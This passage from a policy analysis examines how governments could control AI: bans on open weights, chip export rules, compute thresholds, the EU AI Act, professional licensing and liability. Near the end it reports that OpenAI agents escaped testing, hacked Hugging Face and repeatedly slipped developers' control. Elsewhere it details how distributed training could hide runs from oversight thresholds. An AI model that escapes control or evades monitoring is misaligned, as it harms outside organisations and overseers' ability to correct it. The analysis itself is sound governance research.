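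MacCarthy compares this with the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He answers that governments ban guns anyway, and that they also ban copyright infringement and child pornography, although some people break those laws. He also doubts that a banned model would be easy to get. People need a platform such as Hugging Face to download it or a cloud company to run it, and American law can regulate both. A ban would drive the model underground, and most companies and ordinary users would not look for it there.

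MacCarthy is probably right that a ban would greatly reduce total use, but he gives no estimate of how much it would reduce malicious use. Suppose 1,000 American organisations run a model, ten of them for crime. If a ban persuades 95% of the legitimate users and 20% of the criminals to stop, about 58 organisations still use the model, including eight of the ten criminals.

Whether a restriction stops a criminal would depend on the criminal's skill and money. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), argues that restricting weights makes misuse harder for weaker attackers but does little to stop anyone who can train or steal a model. Discouraging amateurs would be useful if most of the harm came from many small frauds, but it would do almost nothing to prevent an attack by a foreign state.

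The two sides also have different dangers in mind. Amodei's argument concerns people who deliberately misuse a model. MacCarthy also wants to reduce the risks of ordinary use, such as an AI agent that breaks into other companies' systems without anyone intending it. The House chairs worry that American companies depend on Chinese developers and may be running models with hidden flaws. Law-abiding businesses face those risks, so a ban that only they obey can still protect them, though the protection may not be worth the higher prices they would pay.

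MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models and wants to ban only models that have failed a safety assessment. He considers foreign companies, customers and data centres the real gap in enforcement. To narrow it, he would require developers to comply with American safety rules before selling any model in the United States. A developer that only gave its weights away would lose little by being excluded. But Moonshot also sells subscriptions, and the House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The requirement would have more influence over such companies if they earned more from American customers.

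### Defenders and open models

On 24 July, two days after Bessent's warning, technology companies published an open letter against restricting open weights. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The companies admit that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that outside researchers can examine open models for flaws, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

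The experience of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into in July, supports the argument about defenders. Brookings recounts that it turned to a Chinese model because the safeguards on Anthropic's models treated reverse-engineering an exploit like launching one. Mishcon de Reya reports a similar need in its own field. Authorised security testers sometimes have to reproduce real attacks, which commercial models regularly refuse to help with, and some legal work involves privileged documents that cannot leave a firm's own computers.

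These examples show that a total ban would hurt legitimate users, but they don't show that every model should be open. Mishcon de Reya suggests tiered access, in which accountable professionals can use tools that others cannot. Tiered access could have helped Hugging Face without making a model public, if the company had obtained approval before the attack. It would be less useful to a small organisation that realised it needed approval only after a break-in.

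Anthropic was the only leading AI lab that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei agrees with much of the letter, including the claim that open weights strengthen competition, but he doesn't agree that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology it helps attackers more, because a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case.

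Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and DoorDash, one of the three companies that the House committees investigated, also signed the letter. Closed-model companies stand to gain from rules that burden open competitors, as critics including David Sacks argue in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open models that week, days before it signed the letter. Amodei's proposal would partly address this criticism by exempting less capable models from start-ups and universities, though the effect would depend on where officials set the threshold.

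The letter argues for an American open-weight industry and does not mention China. Even if its arguments are right, Congress could restrict particular Chinese models in government systems without limiting American releases.

### China's draft controls

Unlike the American government, China's government has authority over Moonshot and can act before the company publishes anything. In October 2026 it drafted controls on transferring restricted AI technology to foreigners and deploying it overseas. The draft does not cover access over the internet, so a customer in France could keep sending requests to a restricted model on servers in China. The controls would apply to a Chinese company that wanted to install the same model in a French data centre.

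The Chinese approach is nearly the reverse of the American order against Fable 5, which treated foreign access to a hosted model as an export. It lets companies earn money abroad while the weights stay in China, where the authorities can still reach them, but it gives less protection against distillation.

The effect on open-weight models depends on whether the final rules treat publication as a transfer. Publishing a model's weights gives foreigners everything a private transfer would. If the rules cover publication, Chinese officials could stop the next K3 before release, which no American agency can do. If they exempt published material, as American export rules generally do, a company could avoid the controls by publishing its model.

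Chinese policy could support either choice. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The committee also notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the draft did not immediately end open releases.

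## How far does control of chips give control over AI use?

Nobody can delete the published copies of Kimi K3, but running one requires chips. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to hold back Chinese AI by restricting the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Such controls affect anyone who needs hundreds or thousands of chips at once, whether to train a leading model or to serve it to the public. A small group that wants to run one copy needs far fewer.

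### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

A government that wanted to limit AI could try to control training data, algorithms or computing power. The last is the most practical target, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues of a 2024 report by Girish Sastry and 18 co-authors.

They give four reasons. Advanced training is detectable, because it takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a seller can keep them from a particular buyer. Compute is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second. And the supply chain is concentrated, with only one company at some steps. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Ansari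 notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made advanced processors.

Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold than chips. An algorithm fits in an email, and an engineer who changes jobs takes it along. Copying a dataset leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice.

The four properties apply to large amounts of compute, not to every chip. Satellite images and electricity grid records reveal a data centre with 10,000 accelerators but not a server under a desk. Heim and colleagues want rules to leave small-scale computing alone, partly because monitoring it would invade people's privacy and could entrench authoritarian governments. They also warn readers that several of them worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in how governments regulate compute.

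### What training thresholds do

The European Union and California use the amount of computation that went into a model to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers above it must assess risks, report serious incidents, and carry out safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law, applies above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), developers covered by the law must meet transparency requirements, report incidents and make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million for violations.

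A developer that crosses either threshold may still train and release the model after doing the required work. California's penalty is small compared with the cost of training at this scale, so it would do little to deter a developer with much to gain from breaking the law, although bad publicity might.

A fixed threshold loses its grip as algorithms improve. Rahman uses an estimate that developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same level of ability. If an ability takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations today, then after *t* years it takes

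10<sup>25</sup> / 3<sup>*t*</sup>.

If the computation needed to train a model with given capabilities falls threefold each year, a model that now takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold, would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two years and about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> after four, or about 1% of the threshold. A developer could then build a model with the same dangers without the extra duties that apply above the threshold.

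Meanwhile, spending has grown so fast that more and more developers exceed the EU's threshold. The computation used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months, and Rahman cites a 2025 count of more than 30 models above the threshold. Ansari reports that some researchers have recommended raising it to 10<sup>26</sup>. The AI Act allows such updates but has no automatic formula for them.

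Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on what the law is for. If the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else's defences, the threshold should rise as the most advanced models use more compute. If it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall every year as models need less compute to reach that ability, and it will eventually cover many harmless models. Specialised models are already a problem for compute thresholds because they can be highly capable with relatively little training. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, according to Heim and colleagues. A 2023 US executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked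 the order in January 2025.

Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that none of the main threshold regimes imposes any duty based on this later computation. In Ansari's illustration, a system might need 10<sup>26</sup> training operations to solve a problem in one pass, but only 10<sup>24</sup> if it can do more computation while answering. Each answer then takes more computation, so the user needs more chips even though the developer needed fewer.

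### The US rule on overseas data centres

For years, American export rules covered the sale of chips but not the rental of their computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to the Bureau of Industry and Security's old advisory opinions on cloud computing. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that a Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced chips, even for a subsidiary abroad. But the company could rent the same chips in someone else's data centre without a licence.

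A new rule narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, and it applies wherever the data centre is.

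Chip suppliers and data centres must get the licences, and they must investigate who owns and controls their customers. If a data centre takes on a customer that triggers the licence requirement after it has bought its chips, it must get a licence then. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because officials consider smuggling and diversion more likely there. American-owned companies are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports.

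#### How much is a large amount?

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 990 × 16 = 15,840. The threshold therefore equals

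12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s.

If each chip sustained 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, 760 chips would take nearly four months to repeat the initial training of Kimi K2 and about a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough compute from one overseas data centre to train a good model over several months, but it needs a data centre with a licence to train a leading model quickly.

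#### What gives the rule its force

The order against Fable 5 raised the question of whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The new rule largely avoids that question because it regulates what buyers do with exported chips. Washington's main leverage over a data centre in Malaysia is that the operator will want more chips. Operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", and Commerce says it will consider import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

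Officials still have to find out who the real customer is, because a Chinese company could rent through an intermediary. American inspectors also cannot enter a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's consent. Malaysia said on 12 November that it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to the Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026).

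The rule applies whatever the customer uses the compute for, except commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 chips to design medicines needs a licensed supplier, but one that rents them to recommend videos does not.

Officials will also judge each application under the rule case by case, rather than banning sales outright. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* had already introduced this approach in January 2026 for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips, which officials had previously refused by default. Chinese companies' access to American chips therefore depends heavily on how many licences officials grant.

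### Reported effects on Chinese developers

A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that two leading Chinese developers expected delays. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but it expected the gap to grow to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power, which had not happened at the time of the report.

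Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One source partly blamed American companies' increasingly effective protections against distillation. The chip rule can hardly have caused the missed date, because it took effect only on the 19th. But the same source said that Z.ai had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, and that the rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. The rule may therefore add to a delay that private companies' safeguards appear to have partly caused.

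The people behind these accounts may have had reasons to exaggerate. A Chinese company that wants the rule relaxed gains from describing the damage as severe, and a company with a late product can blame foreign restrictions. The Business Times reports that data centre operators in Asia have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, which is some independent evidence that the rule matters.

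A longer interval between releases would give defenders more time. Suppose each Moonshot model starts three months behind the best closed model, which is close to Raschka's figures for K3 and K3.1 Pro. With a release every six months, the lag grows from three months to nine before the next model appears, and averages six. With a release every 12 months, the lag grows to 15 months and averages nine. Moving from six to 12 months between releases would therefore lengthen the average adaptation period by three months, if no other open-weight developer filled the gap.

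Chinese developers are also finding ways to need less compute. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets the model perform as well as those with two to three trillion.

Huawei's growing supply of AI chips gives Chinese developers another source of computing power. By Rahman's figures, a Huawei Ascend 910C performs about 60% as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, and developers can make up the difference by using more chips. The November rule is also meant to slow the growth of this supply by making it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced processors made in foreign factories, but it has little influence over factories inside China. The more chips Huawei can make, the less Moonshot would lose if overseas data centre operators turned it away.

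### Could developers train without a large data centre?

Thresholds and data-centre rules work best if large training runs happen in a few large data centres. Developers have preferred them because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, over connections thousands of times faster than home broadband. Newer methods reduce this traffic by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes.

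Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a simulator to estimate whether a developer could use such methods to hide a large training run. He tested them against the strictest proposal he could find, an international agreement that would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. In his scenario, a wealthy developer keeps every site below the registration limit, links the sites over ordinary internet connections and has up to two years.

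The simulator multiplies the computation that the chips perform by an efficiency factor between 0 and 1:

*C*<sub>local</sub> = *C*<sub>throughput</sub> × *η*.

The factor *η* accounts for the losses from occasional averaging, compressed messages and copies that drift apart. A second factor, *χ*, accounts for the loss from training a model that is too small for the amount of computation, which happens because a small site cannot hold a large model. The product *C*<sub>local</sub> × *χ* is the amount of well-organised computation in one data centre that would have produced an equally good model.

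| Computation achieved, after losses | Whose threshold | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Proposed agreement | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | California's S.B. 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

Rahman concludes that developers could evade every existing or proposed threshold in this way. The last column shows that doing so would be very inefficient at the highest thresholds. A developer that spent $3.8 billion on thousands of hidden sites would get a model about as good as one trained with a fifth as much computation in a single data centre. Distributed training therefore undermines low thresholds much more than high ones.

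The two-year limit also keeps the costs down. Rahman chose it assuming that an agreement has already slowed AI progress. At today's pace of progress, the longest sensible training run by his formula is about four and a half months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. Finishing the same work in six months instead of two years would take at least four times as much hardware, raising the cost from $31 million to more than $120 million.

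The estimates for large runs are uncertain. The largest model publicly trained by these methods, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. The experiments behind the simulator's main factors used at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman extrapolates to up to 250 times that number. He argues that most of his assumptions are pessimistic about the evader's chances, and Covenant-72B performed better than the simulator's initial assumptions implied. But he also assumes that the evader has all the training text it needs.

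A dishonest developer could evade the laws now in force by not reporting its training, without such an elaborate scheme. The scheme would also make no financial sense, because it would cost billions of dollars and complying would cost far less. Hiding training this way becomes attractive only if a government bans something that a developer badly wants to do.

#### Registering clusters

The proposed agreement defines a cluster by its speed alone. Rahman would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Evaders would have to use sites with less memory, and he estimates they would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The cost of reaching 10<sup>25</sup> operations would rise by about half. Ordinary research workstations and single servers would stay below the limit.

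Registration would work mainly by making other kinds of detection easier. More sites require more purchases and involve more landlords and staff who may talk. Suppose a hidden project employs 100 people and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. The same arithmetic makes it hard to restrain many independent actors, but here it makes a project harder to hide. In 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman wants a similar programme for illegal training. He thinks whistleblowing would work well against private developers but poorly against states, whose employees are hard for a foreign programme to reach.

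Chip control therefore gives governments considerable authority over frontier training. It can delay even a capable foreign developer, and hiding one of the largest training runs is expensive and risky. It gives governments much less authority over models that can be trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations or fewer, and models trained with that much compute become more capable every year.

### What chips reveal about use

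Running one copy of Kimi K3 takes about 14 accelerators, less than 2% of the November rule's threshold, so a data centre could supply more than 50 copies to a Chinese company without a licence.

A government could try to learn more from the chips themselves. Ansari's hardware taxonomy rates 20 measures by how close they are to working, and the table lists the main ones.

| Measure | Readiness | What it could tell or do |
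|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | In use | Show how many chips a customer rents, and for how long |
| Software that recognises AI training | Works with cooperative customers | Distinguish training from other computing |
| Customer identity checks | Needs some engineering | Show who is renting |
| Chip registry | Needs some engineering | Show who owns each chip |
| Location checks | Needs some engineering | Show roughly where a chip is |
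| Meters built into chips | Needs research | Count the operations a chip performs |
| Licences that expire | Needs research | Slow or stop a chip without renewed permission |
| Limits on connecting chips | Speculative | Prevent owners from building large clusters |
| Joint approval by several parties | Speculative | Stop a training run from starting without everyone's consent |

Location checks show both the appeal and the limits of such measures. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than

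*d* = *c* × *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* the time for the round trip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. Researchers whom Ansari cites think a network of several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. It would help to catch smugglers. But a chip in Malaysia would pass the test while a company in Beijing rented it over the internet, which is the arrangement that the November rule was written to control.

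Ansari reports estimates that meters and expiring licences would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough new chips contained them. Most chips already in use cannot be upgraded, so their owners would be unaffected until the hardware wore out or became obsolete. The measures that countries would need most to verify a treaty are among the least developed.

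Even a perfect meter would only count a chip's operations, not show what they are for. A chip does the same kind of multiplication whether the model is writing a poem or a program to attack a bank. Controlling use requires looking at the requests and answers, which usually only the company running the model can see.

### Large services

A service for the general public needs many chips. Generating one token takes about two operations per active weight, or about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations for K3. If 100 million people each received 5,000 tokens a day from K3, the service would have to generate about 5.8 million tokens a second, which takes 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. If each chip performed 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about a tenth of an H100's rated speed, the service would need roughly 12,000 chips, or 16 times the threshold in the November rule.

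A company with 12,000 chips cannot easily hide, and it needs suppliers, electricity and paying customers. A government that controls the company's chips can limit how many people the company serves. It can also threaten to cut off supplies unless the company accepts other rules, such as a duty to block certain requests.

Ansari's second taxonomy covers measures that apply while a model is running, such as the filters Anthropic added to Fable 5 and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Of the 20 measures examined, Ansari rated 15 as resting on technology that major providers already use in commercial products. This rating means that the technology exists, not that it is good enough for a regulator. A second rater checked only seven of the measures and agreed with Ansari on five.

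These measures mostly depend on the cooperation of the company running the model. Ansari found none that would be adequate against a state determined to misuse a model it ran itself. Controls on the surrounding platform may survive fine-tuning that removes a model's own safeguards. But a service in China that runs K3 on Huawei chips could leave out all of these controls, and American chip rules would have little effect on it.

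#### Customer checks by cloud companies

Smaller services and private groups often rent their chips, so a cloud company may be able to cut off their access. Some researchers want cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks already must. The 2023 executive order required American providers to check the identity of foreign customers, but this ended when the order was revoked. The November rule brings back a narrower version, which requires data centres to find out who owns their large overseas customers.

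Heim and colleagues would check only direct buyers of large amounts of compute, so ordinary consumers would lose almost no privacy. A provider could do much of this checking with information it already has, such as how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and with how much internet traffic. A cluster that serves a model exchanges data with its users all day, whereas one that trains a model mostly reads data stored nearby. In tests, software that used such signals recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

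Checks designed for training would miss most misuse. A fraud ring that runs one copy of K3 rents about 14 chips, as many as a university laboratory or a small start-up might. To notice the ring, a provider would have to check every customer of that size, and a customer who fails the check can go to another provider or another country. Checking people who only send requests to a hosted model is harder still, because there are so many of them and they can lie. Anthropic's report of 24,000 fraudulent accounts shows that a determined customer can evade checks on a large scale.

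Chip control can therefore keep a service from growing large without permission, and it gives a government a way to pressure the companies that run large services. But it does not reveal what customers do with those services, and it does little to stop small services that cause serious harm.

### Private use

Rules on large computing clusters barely affect people who run models on their own machines. Their laptops and graphics cards are below every threshold in force or under serious discussion, and may have been bought years ago for other purposes. Because small models improve quickly, chip controls delay private use of a new AI capability but seldom prevent it.

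Rahman's memory limit might accidentally give governments more control over AI use than the rules aimed at training. K3's published weights take up at least 1,400 gigabytes, so any single cluster that held them all would exceed the 1,280-gigabyte limit, and its owner would have to register it. A limit based on speed alone would miss the same cluster, because it would have 14 accelerators and the limit is equivalent to 16. The government would learn from registration who could run K3 privately, but not what they did with it. The compressed version of K3, at about 875 gigabytes, would fit below the memory limit, and future models with the same abilities will probably be smaller.

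Lowering the limit would cover more private users, but the burden would grow rapidly. A limit low enough to cover a 16-gigabyte laptop that can run the smaller gpt-oss model would also cover a large share of the world's computers, and Mueller's objection would then be correct.

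## What can regulators do to organisations that use AI?

A hospital that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers no longer needs anything from Moonshot, the model's developer, and it owns too few chips to fall under any current chip rule. But it still has a building, staff, insurance, a licence to treat patients and money in a local bank. A regulator can act against all of these without knowing who trained the model.

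Much of the law that applies to organisations using AI does not mention AI. A bank that refuses people loans because of their ethnic origin breaks the law whether it relied on a hosted model, a downloaded model or a human clerk.

### The AI Act after its timetable changed

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models and for organisations that build AI into a service or use it. Legislators amended it with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates to 8 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments postponed the duties for many "high-risk" systems, banned some additional uses of AI, and gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

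In the table, a system provider is whoever builds an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

| Rules | Who must follow them | Apply from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans, for example on social scoring and on reading employees' emotions | System providers and deployers | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Model developers | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
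| Disclosure of chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition | System providers and deployers | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties for standalone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit | System providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | System providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

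For a large company, the limit is the higher figure, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €700 million for a banned practice. For a small company, it is usually the lower one. Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* stresses that these are maximums and that the actual fine depends on the case.

Deployers must already help their staff understand the AI systems they work with, and since August they must also tell people about certain uses of AI. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) gives the example of a shop whose cameras analyse customers' expressions to choose which advertisements to show them. The shop has to put up a clear notice, even if another company made the software.

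Legislators postponed several of the Act's duties, including the stricter ones for hospitals, banks and employers. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write the technical standards that companies will use to comply. For now, the Act therefore places the weakest constraints on the organisations that regulators can reach most easily.

#### Open-weight models and foreign companies

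Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, licences that restrict use once a company has many users don't qualify for the exemption either. Some new Chinese licences may therefore not qualify, because they make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements.

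Yicai notes that the Act applies to foreign companies that supply AI systems to the European market or whose systems produce results that organisations in the EU use. The AI Office can demand a developer's documents, test its model, order changes, have the model taken off the market and fine the developer. An order against Moonshot might stop it from offering K3 in Europe, but a regulator would have to deal with a hospital directly to control a copy already on the hospital's servers.

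### An employer with a downloaded model

Suppose a French retailer downloads an open-weight model, and its own engineers use it to build a program that ranks job applicants. The retailer doesn't sell the program, and no outside company supports it.

The AI Act classes software that ranks applicants as high-risk. The retailer is both system provider and deployer because it built the system and uses it under its own name. The table compares its duties from December 2027 with those of an employer that buys a finished product.

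| Duty | Employer buys a product | Employer builds on a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks, test accuracy and write technical documentation | Vendor | Employer |
| Check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and register it | Vendor | Employer |
| Assign trained people who can overrule the system | Employer | Employer |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Employer | Employer |
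| Tell applicants and workers' representatives that it is in use | Employer | Employer |
| Document the underlying model | Model developer | Model developer, unless exempt |

An employer that goes without a vendor therefore has more duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes responsible for the model itself only if its changes, such as fine-tuning, take more than a third of the computation used for the original training. For Kimi K2, that would mean running 2,000 chips for about two weeks, far more computation than an employer would use for a hiring tool.

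The retailer may struggle to carry out some of these duties. If the developer is exempt from documenting the model, the retailer may be unable to find out what the training data contained. It would then have to look for bias by testing the finished system on sample applications.

Other laws already apply to organisations that use AI. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), generally forbids them to let software alone make decisions that seriously affect a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The retailer may therefore break the law even if a recruiter approves every ranking, if the recruiter does so without reading the applications. Equality law also forbids the retailer to discriminate, whatever method it uses.

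A regulator can look for discrimination without examining the weights. A guideline that US agencies adopted in 1978 compares selection rates:

ratio = selection rate of the less successful group / selection rate of the more successful group.

If a hiring program shortlists 18% of women and 30% of men, the ratio of the two rates is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, and the employer has to explain the difference. It may have a good explanation, such as a qualification that the job requires. To calculate the ratio, the regulator needs only the applications and the results, which the employer holds and a court can order it to hand over.

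### Enforcement so far

Enforcement of the AI Act has so far consisted mainly of requests for information. The AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

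In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The largest confirmed part in the July attack on Hugging Face was played by an internal research model that OpenAI had never released. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that such models are outside the Act. If the Act doesn't cover them, a developer could avoid its duties when the developer knows least about what a new model will do.

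The regulators are also short of staff and information. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

For the French retailer, a national authority matters more than the AI Office. Yicai reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. Employers in a country without a working authority have little to fear from the Act, however high the maximum fine.

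Even a well-established regulator may wait years to collect the fines it imposes. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland, has imposed fines of about €4.5 billion. Companies have paid barely €20 million, less than 0.5 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). They don't have to pay a fine until a court confirms it.

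These companies are using their right to go to court, and the regulator can eventually collect from their Irish assets, but delay makes a fine cheaper. If a company can earn 5% a year on its money and owes no interest on the fine, a €100 million fine paid five years later costs it about €78 million in today's terms (100 / 1.05<sup>5</sup>). An order to stop using a system can be more effective than a fine because it can cost the company money immediately.

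### Control through professional licences

Some activities, such as prescribing medicine, are illegal without a licence, so a government can set conditions before an AI system does any of this work. A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 allows an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The company calls the pilot the first of its kind in the United States. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

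Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. The state relaxes its supervision in stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before it takes effect.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a sample each week.

The number of patients in each stage determines which errors physicians are likely to find. The formula for the chance of at least one violation also applies to errors, if physicians recognise every serious error they see. With one such error in 100 decisions, the chance of finding at least one is 63% after 100 patients and over 99% after 500. With one in 1,000, it is about 10% after 100 patients and 39% after 500. So the first two stages would very probably reveal a common error but might well miss a rare one. Missing one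 is harder to accept for drugs such as blood thinners, where a single error can kill, than for acne creams.

Utah's control doesn't depend on who developed the model. If Nolla switched to a downloaded model, the company would still need the state's permission, and pharmacists would still refuse prescriptions from an unauthorised system. Someone with acne can get advice from a model on a laptop without the state knowing, but the licence still controls access to prescription drugs.

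Licences also give individual professionals a reason to be careful. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge relied on an ordinary rule that lawyers must check what they file. Other lawyers have since made the same mistake despite the threat of punishment, but courts can always identify who is responsible because a lawyer has to sign the document.

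### Liability and California's suit against OpenAI

Liability lets courts act after harm occurs, even if no legislator foresaw it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about his fare. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

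A much larger case began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over about two and a half days, that the company ignored or missed signs of their escape, and that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

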